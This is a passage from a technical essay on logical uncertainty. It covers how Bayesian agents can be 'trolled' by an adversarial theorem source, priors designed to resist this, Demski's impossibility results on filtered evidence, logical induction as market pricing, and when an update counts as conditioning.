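Despite these complaints, the agent's beliefs are not arbitrary. They respect every propositional relation the source has revealed, and their limits do not depend on the order of the theorems. But the consistency check is demanding and gives the agent little mathematical insight. Known methods for testing propositional consistency can take exponential time, and *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* objects that an agent which fully enforces it can never be uncertain about a hard puzzle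 in propositional logic, although real reasoners are. The post proposes replacing this built-in check with a changing pool of faster ones, which the agent would learn from the theorems it sees.

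## Can an agent protect itself by learning how its source chooses theorems?

An agent with the Eisenstat prior resists trolls without learning anything about its source. A person in the ball pit does better, because they notice that a friend is picking out red balls and discount those balls as evidence. We might hope that an agent could likewise learn that its source shows only evidence against x, and stop lowering its probability for x in response.

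*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses a coin example to show how much the choice of evidence can matter. A coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and both biases are equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses were heads. The essay concludes that the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention. Three possible rules give very different results.

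| How the speaker chose | Odds of a heads bias | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Picked those three tosses in advance and reported the results | 8:1 | 89% |
| Picked three of the heads at random, having tossed at least three | 1.4:1 | 59% |
| Reported every head | 1:16 | 6% |

In the last row, the speaker's silence reveals that the other seven tosses were tails.

The hope is that an agent that can predict a troll's theorems has little to learn from them. If the agent was already nearly certain of x→y, a proof of it should hardly change the odds of x. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski wished for a prior that only a source with more processing power than the agent could troll. An agent could then avoid misleading itself by spending more computing power on its beliefs than on its theorem prover. He thought such a result unlikely but had not ruled it out.

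### A troll that does no planning

In a May 2016 follow-up to the trolling theorem, Demski argues that an agent can't beat a troll by predicting it. The earlier troll searched for theorems that the agent would find surprising, which meant running the agent's program many times. The new troll ignores the agent's beliefs and runs an ordinary theorem prover, which produces the theorems of PA in some order y₁, y₂, y₃, …. The troll proves x→y₁, x→y₂, x→y₃ and so on to the agent. It can also go as slowly as we like, proving trivial theorems such as x→(a∨¬a) while the prover runs.

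Suppose the agent updates directly on theorems. By the same calculation as for a single implication, the odds of x after n steps are

P(x ∧ y₁ ∧ … ∧ yₙ) / P(¬x).

The denominator stays fixed, and the numerator tends to the total probability of the completions of PA in which x holds, which is zero under every computable, propositionally coherent prior. Repeating the step that produces improbable theorems yields groups of theorems whose joint probability given x is as small as we like, and a troll that goes through all the theorems eventually covers each group. The odds of x therefore tend to zero.

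Proving ¬x→y₁, ¬x→y₂ and so on raises the odds in the same way. The troll can make the belief swing by watching P(x) and switching lists at the right moments.

More computing power does not protect the agent. Let pₙ be the probability it gives to yₙ, given x and the earlier theorems on the list. The numerator is P(x) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which would stay above some positive number if the predictions approached 1 quickly enough. A Bayesian predictor achieves this for any pattern to which its prior gives positive probability. But the prior gives probability zero to the pattern here, which is that x and all the theorems of PA are true. The agent's predictions may therefore improve as the list goes on, but they can't improve fast enough to keep the numerator from approaching zero.

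This result is strange because the troll may be running a simple, fast program that the agent could run itself. Demski concludes that blocking the troll requires a prior that is uncomputable, incoherent, or less able to learn that a consistent pattern will continue.

The exception is an agent that has already proved y and conditioned on it. For that agent x→y is certain, so a proof of it changes nothing. An agent whose own prover stays ahead of the troll is therefore safe, as long as the troll doesn't influence the order in which that prover works. If the agent stays ahead by guessing what the troll will prove next and proving it first, the troll still chooses what the agent conditions on. The exception doesn't help an agent misled by its own prover, which is Demski's main worry, because that agent has no second prover that could prove y first.

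### The version for provability

Demski's own argument concerns an agent that updates on provability, and he presents it as a sketch. After n steps, the odds that PA does not refute x are

P(◊x ∧ □(x→y₁) ∧ … ∧ □(x→yₙ)) / P(¬◊x),

so he needs the numerator to tend to zero. Suppose it doesn't. Then a random theory drawn from the prior has a positive chance of containing □(x→yₙ) for every n. It also has a positive chance of containing x. A theory that contains all of these contains every theorem of PA, so the sketch concludes that completions of PA have positive probability, which is impossible.

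The last step does not follow, because two events can each have positive probability without ever happening together. A theory that contains ◊x and every □(x→yₙ) can also contain ¬x. The sketch does not rule out that x is false in nearly all the theories that contain the whole list.

We can repair the argument by removing any reference to whether x is true. This repair is a reconstruction, not Demski's proof. Suppose the numerator tends to a positive limit L.

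1. Choose n large enough that the numerator is already below L/0.9. Let A be the event that ◊x holds and the first n implications are provable.
2. Every theorem s appears somewhere on the troll's list, so the probability of A together with □(x→s) is at least L. Hence P(□(x→s) | A) is above 0.9.
3. If s is an anti-theorem, then P(□(x→¬s) | A) is above 0.9 instead, so P(□(x→s) | A) is below 0.1, as in the corrected proof of Theorem 1.
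4. A program could therefore separate theorems from anti-theorems by calculating P(□(x→s) | A), which no program can do. So L must be zero.

The simple troll therefore drives P(◊x) to zero, and P(x) with it, for every agent that gives some probability to PA refuting x.

### A prior that learns rules

Neither of these agents distinguishes between a sentence being true (or provable) and the source choosing to show it. The Eisenstat prior does, so it seems a better starting point for an agent that learns about its source. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, posted nine days after *An Untrollable Mathematician*, extends that prior so the agent can learn.

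The extension replaces the fixed test for propositional consistency with a pool of programs. Each program reads a list of sentences and either accepts or rejects it. The process builds its list of assertions in rounds:

1. Draw a program at random. Add it to the pool if it keeps to a set time limit and accepts the list at every stage so far.
2. Draw a sentence φ from μ, which gives every sentence the same weight as its negation.
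3. Run each program in the pool on the list with φ added, and on the list with ¬φ added. Permanently remove any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. Compare the total weight of the programs that accept only φ with the total weight of those that accept only ¬φ. Choose between φ and ¬φ at random in proportion to these weights, add the winner to the list, and remove the programs that opposed it.

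For example, if programs with a total weight of 0.03 accept only φ and programs with a total weight of 0.01 accept only ¬φ, the process adds φ with probability 3/4.

The time limit and the rule against rejecting both sentences are there to keep the probabilities computable. Every round adds either φ or ¬φ, so no sentence is likely to stay unsettled for long, just as under the Eisenstat prior. The author first considered programs that print infinite lists of sentences, as in the modified Demski prior, but no one can know how long to wait for such a program to print x.

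A program in the pool could enforce propositional consistency, if the time limit allows. Another could reject any list that contains both "machine M outputs φ" and ¬φ. An agent that had seen M's outputs confirmed many times would give this second rule more weight, and would then trust M about sentences that were too hard for the agent to prove. The author argues informally that the agent learns correct rules, because a correct rule never makes a mistake, while a program that conflicts with it is removed at the first sentence that program gets wrong. The total weight of the conflicting programs still to be removed should therefore shrink towards zero.

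The post proves none of this. Under the heading "Handwaving", it claims that

- a program can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy in a known time,
- the agent can make Bayesian updates on both sentences and rules,
- as the agent reads theorems, it learns every correct rule that a program can check within the time limit, and
- its beliefs become coherent in the limit, even without a full test of propositional consistency.

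The author later found a flaw in the argument for the last claim. The argument replaced a full consistency test with a simpler rule, which rejects a list only if it contains some premises, the statement that those premises imply ¬φ, and φ itself. Checking this takes little more than looking through the list. But suppose the list contains a, b, a→φ and b→¬φ. This list does not yet break the rule, because it contains neither φ nor ¬φ, but adding either one will break it. A full consistency test would have rejected the fourth sentence.

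When the process draws φ, the easily computed rule rejects both options, and step 3 removes the rule from the pool. An agent that runs the process far enough ahead can foresee this. It becomes nearly certain that the rule has held so far but will eventually fail, although the rule will in fact always hold. The author suggests letting the process stop when it gets stuck, and rescaling the probabilities of x and ¬x so that they again add up to 1. In a final edit, the author claims that these probabilities can still be calculated in a known time, with very loose bounds, and promises a proof.

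Even with that repair, the agent could not learn how a troll chooses theorems. A program that encoded the troll's habit would accept a list only if the next sentence had the form x→y. For almost any other sentence φ, it would have to reject both φ and ¬φ, so step 3 would remove the program. The pool can therefore represent rules about which sentences are true together, but not about which truths the source will mention. The author sees a similar difficulty. An agent may reasonably believe that neither x nor ¬x will turn up for an astronomically long time, but a process that is nearly sure to settle x in a known time cannot represent that belief.

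The post also does not claim that the new prior resists trolling. Under the Eisenstat prior, the probability of x could not fall below μ(x) because the process accepted any open x that it drew. With the pool, the programs that reject x may outweigh those that reject ¬x by any margin, and nothing prevents a source from choosing theorems that cause this.

### Trusting a source that one can predict

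Demski describes a more general obstacle in the 2020 post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*. To condition on a report, a listener must reason about the speaker's rule for choosing what to say. Demski argues that this can be extremely hard to compute, even when the rule is so simple that the listener can predict the speaker's next statement.

He makes three assumptions about the listener:

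- **Rich hypotheses.** For any set of statements that a program can list, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing that set. The speaker may do this very slowly, repeating something like 1 = 1 while it works.
- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** The listener distinguishes between X and "the speaker claims X at time t", but is certain of X given that claim. The speaker can select evidence but can't falsify it.
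- **Minimal consistency.** P(X) + P(¬X) is never more than 1.

No listener whose beliefs a program can compute satisfies all three. The argument again uses a speaker who works through the theorems of PA.

1. Let H be the hypothesis that the speaker will list all the theorems of PA, and nothing else, in one particular order. By the first assumption, some such H has positive probability.
2. Suppose the speaker's claims match H for a long time. Every rival hypothesis that predicts something different eventually fails, so after finitely many claims the listener gives H a probability above 0.9.
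3. For every theorem y, H specifies a time at which the speaker will claim y. The listener therefore gives that future claim a probability above 0.9. Since it is certain that whatever the speaker claims is true, it must also give y a probability above 0.9 *now*.
4. By minimal consistency, every anti-theorem now has a probability below 0.1.
5. The listener's beliefs therefore separate theorems from anti-theorems, so no program can compute them.

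The conflict arises even if the listener never meets such a speaker. A program that could compute the original beliefs could also compute the beliefs that result from conditioning on finitely many claims, so the original beliefs must already be uncomputable.

We can extend this argument to the simple troll, who proves x→y for every theorem y. Suppose a computable, propositionally coherent listener trusts the troll and has become certain of its plan except for a probability of ε. It must then give each x→y a probability of at least 1 − ε. If c is an anti-theorem, ¬c is one of the y's, so x and c are both true with probability at most ε. It follows that

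P(x→c) = 1 − P(x) + P(x ∧ c) ≤ 1 − P(x) + ε.

If P(x) were above 2ε, this would be less than 1 − ε, and the listener's opinions about implications from x would separate theorems from anti-theorems. So P(x) is at most 2ε. For example, a listener that is 99% sure it has recognised the troll's plan must give x a probability of 2% or less. Recognising the plan therefore doesn't protect the listener as long as it keeps trusting the troll and its beliefs stay coherent and computable.

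### Which assumption should go?

Eisenstat's agent gives up rich hypotheses about how its source chooses theorems. It is certain of every sentence it sees, and its beliefs are computable and consistent, so it must give probability zero to any particular infinite list that contains all the theorems of PA. It meets this requirement because it treats every assertion as a fresh random draw.

Giving up minimal consistency is unattractive because a listener with P(X) + P(¬X) above 1 would pay more than £1 for a pair of bets that returns exactly £1.

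The same contradiction follows if the listener's belief in the speaker's honesty is slightly weaker. Suppose the listener expects each of the speaker's claims to be true with probability only 0.8, even after everything it has heard. With 90% confidence in H, it still gives every theorem a probability above 0.72 and every anti-theorem a probability below 0.28.

One commenter proposed a larger change, which was to replace the belief that the speaker is honest with a weaker one, such as "whatever the speaker says within the next 1,000 steps is true". The original belief covers everything the speaker will *ever* say, so the listener would have to look arbitrarily far ahead to apply it. The weaker belief limits the search. Demski replied that this departs radically from the standard treatment of filtered evidence, where observing X implies X. An outside observer could see that the agent was approximating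 a belief in perfect honesty, but the agent itself could not conceive of perfect honesty. He would prefer an agent that could suspect its source of being perfectly honest and then use approximations to reason about that suspicion.

Another commenter doubted that the theorem has anything to do with honesty or filtered evidence. In their view, the problem is expecting the listener to already know everything the speaker will eventually say, since no one can perfectly model a speaker as complex as themselves, whether or not the speaker tells the truth.

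The first commenter answered that neither belief causes trouble alone, but an agent that learns both may be unable to act on them together. In the commenter's example, Bob and Carol ask Alice questions and then reveal the correct answers. If Alice learns only that both are honest, she can remember every answer and repeat it when either of them asks the same question again. If she learns only how Carol works, she can simulate Carol and get all of Carol's questions right. But if she combines the two beliefs, then whenever Bob asks something new, she ought to work out whether Carol will ever answer that question, and this search may never end.

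Demski agreed that each assumption is harmless on its own, and pointed out that each is compatible with having a perfect model of Carol among one's hypotheses. He added that a Bayesian can't keep the two beliefs separate as Alice does, because a Bayesian immediately assigns probability 1 to everything a hypothesis implies, conditional on that hypothesis.

The sceptical commenter is right that honesty is not essential. Suppose the listener has opinions about sentences like "the speaker will claim s at some time", and these opinions respect what H implies. Once the listener is 90% confident of H, it gives such a sentence a probability of at least 0.9 if s is a theorem and at most 0.1 if it is not. A program could then use these probabilities to decide which sentences PA proves, even if the listener had no idea whether the speaker was truthful. Belief in honesty creates the same difficulty for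 a listener that has no opinions about "at some time", because it makes the present probability of s depend on claims at every future time.

In the same exchange, Demski accepted that he had written the post more for orthodox Bayesians than for people who already followed this research. For people following the research, he thought it would be better framed as a negative result about whether Eisenstat's prior can be modified to allow richer learning. If a modified prior remains computable and minimally consistent, and still treats every assertion as true, it must give probability zero to a source that reads out the theorems of PA in a fixed order.

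## Must learning from a proof be a Bayesian update at all?

Every agent discussed so far conditions when it sees a proof, and the question has been which event it should condition on. Demski insisted on conditioning because he thought that an agent planning ahead would rewrite any later self that didn't condition. In June 2016, in the post where he questioned GLS-coherence, he concluded that he had confused two kinds of approval in this argument.

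Let B be the evidence that will change the agent's mind, such as the next proof it sees, and let b be one of the forms this evidence could take. P stands for the agent's present beliefs, and P_b for the beliefs it will adopt if it sees b, by whatever method. Bayes-endorsement means that the later beliefs match the present conditional probabilities:

P_b(φ) = P(φ | B = b) for every sentence φ.

Plan-endorsement means that the present self approves of the plans its later self will make. If U is utility and P_new stands for whatever beliefs the agent ends up with, the plan that maximises

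E(U | plan), calculated with P_b,

must also maximise

E(U | plan and P_new = P_b), calculated with P.

Demski had taken it to be almost trivial that an agent with the second property must have the first. If your later self's beliefs differ from your conditional probabilities, surely the two of you will disagree about some plan. To see why this fails, he considers a stronger form of plan-endorsement, which requires the present self to defer to its later self on every question:

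P(φ | P_new = f) = f(φ) for every sentence φ and every set of beliefs f.

This is close to what philosophers call the reflection principle. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) traces the principle to work by Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen in the 1980s. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle also satisfies plan-endorsement, because when it supposes that its later beliefs will be f, it evaluates every plan with f.

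### Approving of a later self that one cannot predict

According to Demski, strong plan-endorsement implies Bayes-endorsement if the agent can predict its own reaction to the evidence, so that P(P_new = P_b | B = b) = 1. The implication also needs an assumption that his post does not mention. An agent that ignores all evidence and keeps the beliefs P forever, for example, predicts itself perfectly and defers to its later self, because the two agree about everything. But P(φ | B = b) may be very different from P(φ), in which case Bayes-endorsement fails.

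The implication holds if the later self is also certain of what it saw, so that P_b(B = b) = 1. By strong plan-endorsement, the present self is then certain that B = b, given P_new = P_b. Since it is also certain of the reverse, it treats the two events as the same, and

P(φ | B = b) = P(φ | P_new = P_b) = P_b(φ).

An agent that remembers the proofs it reads meets the extra condition. But a bounded reasoner may still be unable to predict what it will think after reading them, because its later self may do more computing than its present self can. Suppose that after reading a proof of t, the later self will carry out a long calculation and give x a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3. The present self can't do the calculation, considers both results equally likely, and would trust either one. So P(x | proof of t) is 0.6. If the result is 0.3, the later belief will differ from the conditional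 probability, even though the present self would trust that result.

Now suppose someone will offer the agent a £1 bet at even odds, for or against x, after t is proved. If the agent commits now to betting on x, it expects to gain 20p. If it leaves the choice to its later self, it expects to gain 80p if the calculation gives 0.9 and 40p if it gives 0.3, for an average of 60p. It therefore prefers a later self that departs from its conditional probabilities to one that sticks to them. In the earlier example with x→y, the agent wanted to remove the rule to condition on the bare theorem because it could predict exactly which bad bet the rule would lead to.

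Demski concluded that an updateless agent might manage with a very simple prior, with almost no structure except trust in a good method of revising beliefs after a proof. The evidence-ignoring agent shows that such trust helps little unless the method is good.

### Beliefs as market prices

Three months later, Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method that does not rely on conditioning. Each day, the agent posts prices between $0 and $1 for sentences of arithmetic, and it must buy or sell shares at those prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a probability of 0.3. Each day, a theorem prover also adds theorems to a list. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

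The agent trades against programs called traders, which place buy and sell orders each day based on the prices so far. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only traders whose running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Each day, a trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of truth values that is propositionally consistent with the theorems proved by then. A trader exploits the agent if these values, over all days, stay above some fixed floor but have no upper bound. The agent is a logical inductor if no such polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices.

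Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day may be in debt until the proof appears, but gains 50 cents a day from then on, and so exploits the agent. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves φ ∨ ψ but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof of φ ∨ ψ appears, every remaining truth assignment makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

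Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any list of theorems that a program can generate, some program computes prices no trader can exploit. Their program combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and looks each day for prices at which the supertrader would not trade. This is possible because a trader's orders are required to vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at any other price, when it is false, so it would trade at every price. If its orders change gradually, it does nothing at some price in between.

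### Why the price has to settle

If the price of an undecidable sentence x fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a simple trader could repeatedly buy shares of x below 40 cents and sell them above 60 cents.

1. Wait until x costs less than 40 cents, and buy one share.
2. Wait until x costs more than 60 cents, and sell the share.
3. Go back to step 1.

Each round earns at least 20 cents. The trader never owns more than one share and never pays more than 40 cents for it, so its holdings are never worth less than −40 cents, whether x is true or false. If the price kept swinging, the trader's profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor does not allow this, so the price must eventually stop crossing the gap. The same argument works for any other gap, however narrow, so the price converges. (The full proof replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual ones, to keep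 the trader's orders continuous.)

This trader ignores which theorems appear and why, so the price converges whatever order the proofs arrive in. A troll may even run the agent's program and choose each theorem in response to the latest prices. If the agent sets its prices using only the theorems it has seen, the troll and the agent together generate a computable list of theorems, and the guarantee applies to that list.

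The same trader would make a large profit against the coin-flip agent, which never learns to expect the swings. The trader would buy x at about 0.1 cents and sell it at about 99.9 cents each time a troll pushed the agent's belief back up.

A troll can still find theorems that a logical inductor is unsure of. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The inductor's program computes that price, so PA proves either χₙ or its negation. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows, so every day there is a new theorem to which the inductor gives a probability of about one half. A source can always prove that x implies this theorem, and an agent that conditioned on such implications would be trollable. But a logical inductor's later prices are not its earlier prices conditioned on the new theorem, so it can learn that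 such implications are not evidence about x.

A logical inductor learns other patterns before the proofs arrive. If a fast program can write down a series of theorems, the inductor's price for the n-th one on day n approaches $1, however long the proof takes. The implications x→y₁, x→y₂ and so on, each of which halved the coin-flip agent's odds, form such a series, so the thousandth already has a high price before it is proved.

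### Limits and conditioning

Garrabrant and colleagues use further traders to prove that the limiting prices are coherent with PA. If a theorem's price stayed at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then earn about 5 cents a day by buying one share. If PA proved that φ and ψ are not both true, but the price of φ ∨ ψ stayed above the sum of the prices of φ and ψ, a trader could sell one share of φ ∨ ψ and buy one share each of φ and ψ. The payoffs would cancel under every remaining assignment, and the trader would keep the difference in price.

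The limit for an undecidable sentence also lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the algorithm meets the part of the coherence standard that concerns limits. It may not meet the other part, because its prices on a particular day can violate even propositional logic, although some versions of the algorithm avoid this.

We can still condition each day's prices in a logical inductor on some sentence ψ, and the resulting prices form a logical inductor over the list of theorems with ψ added. We could instead add ψ to the list and run the algorithm from scratch. Both methods produce logical inductors over the same axioms, but the theorem does not guarantee that they agree on sentences those axioms leave undecided. So the first form of the two-update problem remains, as a difference between two agents that both satisfy the criterion.

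### What the guarantee leaves open

The convergence theorem guarantees that the number of swings is finite but sets no bound on it. A trader exploits the agent only if the trader's gains grow without bound, so an agent that loses a million dollars to the trader above and then settles down still satisfies the criterion. At 20 cents a round, a million dollars covers five million swings between 40 and 60 cents.

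We could also replace a logical inductor's first million price lists with arbitrary ones and still have a logical inductor, since a trader can gain only a finite amount in a million days. Demski and colleagues warn that the early beliefs of a logical inductor "can be almost anything". Garrabrant and colleagues themselves describe the convergence bounds as poor and the algorithm as impractical. In theory, the Eisenstat prior gives more protection to someone who has to act on a particular day, because its bound, though weak, holds at every stage, whereas the logical inductor's prices are guaranteed to stay away from 0 and 1 only in the limit.

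The theorem also does not guarantee that the limit is the same for every order of the proofs. For a sentence that PA decides, the limit is 0 or 1 in any order. For an undecidable sentence, the criterion leaves a lot of freedom in the limit, as an example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* suggests. An agent can take either $5 or $10. One trader starts with most of the wealth in the market and bets that the agent would do worse if it took the $10, so the agent believes this and always takes the $5. The bets are conditional on the agent taking the $10, which never happens, so the trader gets its money back and can make the same bets the next day.

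A trader with enough wealth should have much the same power over an undecidable sentence, because no proof will settle the trader's bets. If so, two logical inductors can have different limits for the same x. We could then write a program that runs one of them if the first theorem it receives is t₁, and the other otherwise. This program would be a logical inductor whatever the order of the theorems, but its limit for x would depend on which theorem came first. An agent with the Eisenstat prior reaches the same limit in every order.

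Generalisations raise a different problem. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can prove this only for one input at a time. By day n, a logical inductor learns to expect one of these outputs for the n-th input, perhaps long before anyone could run the program that far. But its probability for the general claim stays below 1 even in the limit. Gaifman's condition requires certainty once every instance has been proved, and no computable method can satisfy this condition and also converge to coherent beliefs. The weak and strong agents in Christiano's paradox could therefore both learn to predict the machine while remaining unsure of the generalisation. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave unclear whether a logical inductor makes good use of old evidence, the subject of Glymour's original complaint.

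### When does a change of belief count as conditioning?

A logical inductor does not condition its prices on the theorems it sees, but this does not yet show that its updates are non-Bayesian, since they might amount to conditioning on something else. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out in 1982 when a change of belief can be represented in this way. Let P be the old beliefs and P′ the new ones, over the same set of worlds. We look for a larger space, with additional events that the agent may have no words for, in which P′ is the result of conditioning P on some event E. As Huttegger presents the result, such a space exists exactly when there is a number K such that

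P′(w) ≤ K × P(w) for every world w.

If there are finitely many worlds, this means only that no world goes from probability zero to a positive probability. Pettigrew's method of removing worlds and rescaling the rest, also called superconditioning, applies this idea.

We can construct E as the arrival of a report. Let K be the largest ratio of new to old probability, and let the report arrive in world w with probability P′(w)/(K × P(w)). Bayes' rule then turns P into P′. In the toy version of the Demski prior, adding a∨b as an axiom gave different beliefs from conditioning on a∨b. For the axiom update, K is 0.375/0.25 = 1.5, which gives the last column of the table.

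| a | b | Before | a∨b as an axiom | Probability that the report arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| true | false | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 |
| false | true | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 |
| false | false | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

So adding the axiom is the same as conditioning on a report that always arrives if exactly one of a and b is true, and arrives with probability 2/3 if both are. Under the Eisenstat prior, this report can be the event that a∨b is the first assertion. If μ gives a∨b negligible weight, the probability of that event varies between the four worlds in these proportions. The update that looked non-Bayesian is therefore a Bayesian update on a different event, namely that a∨b is asserted first.

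This makes it too easy for a single update to qualify. Huttegger therefore considers all the beliefs an agent might end up with, and asks when one larger space can represent every possible change as learning which of several exclusive events occurred. He proves that it can exactly when the old beliefs are a weighted average of the possible new ones. An agent that gives x a probability of 0.5 and will move to either 0.9 or 0.3 meets this condition, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. An agent that starts at 0.5 and will move to either 0.9 or 0.6 does not, although either move would be acceptable by itself. Every proof it might see would raise its belief in x, so it should have raised that belief already.

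An update can pass even this test without being a good one. Huttegger describes an agent that will end up with one of two sets of beliefs, each assigning probability 0.9 to the claim that the agent has the *other* set. These beliefs are obviously defective, but their average is an acceptable prior, so the change passes the test. He concludes that representability is at best a necessary condition for rational learning. The trollable agents, which condition on theorems or on their provability, pass without needing a larger space.

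Huttegger's theorems are also limited to finite and countably infinite sets of worlds, and he leaves the uncountable case open. PA has uncountably many completions, so the theorems apply to an agent's beliefs about any finite list of sentences but not, so far, to all its beliefs about arithmetic at once.

Some changes in belief still cannot be represented as conditioning, even on a larger space. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor may assign probability 1 to something false and later lower that probability, as long as it doesn't repeat this mistake in a pattern that a trader could predict. Its probability for the truth then rises from zero to a positive value, which violates Diaconis and Zabell's condition. In this sense, logical induction goes beyond Bayesian updating, and it needs to because it starts with nearly arbitrary beliefs.

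### Trusting beliefs that one does not yet have

If a later belief need not match a present conditional probability, an agent needs some other reason to leave decisions to its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) contains one candidate, a theorem that a logical inductor's price for a sentence today is approximately the price it expects to post on a chosen later day. This resembles Huttegger's condition and has the same weakness. Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of 0.5 and expects its later self to work out the answer and then believe the opposite. It expects a later probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false, which averages 0.5, but it would be foolish to let that later self place any bets.

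Strong plan-endorsement would rule this case out, but it is too strong. Let λ be the sentence "my later probability for λ is below 1/2". If the agent supposes that its later probability for λ will be 0.5, it can work out that λ is false, so it should give λ a probability of 0 on that supposition. If it supposes that the later probability will be 0.4, it can work out that λ is true. It cannot defer to any later probability for λ. Garrabrant and colleagues use a sentence of this kind to reject a similar principle, and the argument applies equally to Demski's. The present self does better than the later one here because the supposition gives it exact information about what the later self believes.

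They prove a weaker principle in which the agent gets only blurred information. Let S be 0 if the later price of φ is at most p, let it rise steadily to 1 as that price goes from p to p + δ, and let it remain at 1 above that. Write [φ] for the quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that vanishes over time,

E([φ] × S) ≥ p × E(S).

So a logical inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above roughly 0.7, is already at least about 0.7. Demski's argument requires this sort of trust, which doesn't depend on the agent predicting what its later self will conclude. Like the other guarantees, however, this one is asymptotic.

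An agent also should not always trust its later beliefs. The standard counterexamples to the reflection principle involve forgetting, misinformation and manipulation. A troll's selection of true theorems is an example of manipulation.

*Understanding Trust* counts one self as trusting another if the first doesn't want to modify the second. Following work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, Demski and colleagues adopt the "Vingean Principle", which requires a result about trust to allow for a later self whose actions the present self can't predict. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that uses a simple form of UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself.

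One assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best option it can identify for that choice now. This is hard to accept. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concedes that the assumption almost violates the principle. The proof also has the agent calculate expectations about its own expectations, which requires a theory of bounded reasoning. The authors would like to use logical induction for this, but have only conjectures about how to adapt it.

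Part of the obstacle is that UDT evaluates its policies from a prior, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* objects that a logical inductor has no Bayesian prior to go back to. *Understanding Trust* describes an unpublished proposal of Eisenstat's, called Bayesian Logical Induction, that tries to supply one. It starts with a logical inductor that is propositionally coherent every day. On any given day, the traders deal only in a limited set of sentences, and the agent can assign prices to the rest without risking exploitation. A complete description of tomorrow's prices is far too long to be among the traded sentences. Eisenstat uses this freedom to require that, for every possible price list q,

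P(φ | tomorrow's list is q) = q(φ),

and that today's price for φ equal the average of q(φ) over all the possible lists, weighted by their probabilities. (Rounding the prices keeps the number of lists finite.) When the new list appears, the agent adopts it by conditioning on the fact that it has appeared. It performs a Bayesian update after all, but the event is neither the theorem nor its provability nor its assertion. The agent conditions on what its own further thinking has led it to believe.

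These requirements do not ensure that the agent has sensible expectations about its own thinking. It can satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, but then every price change is an update on an event of probability zero. That certainty would probably conflict with its beliefs about the traded sentences, since a logical inductor learns from experience that its prices change. Demski and colleagues therefore consider the proposal incomplete and think untraded sentences need further coherence conditions, which nobody has worked out yet.
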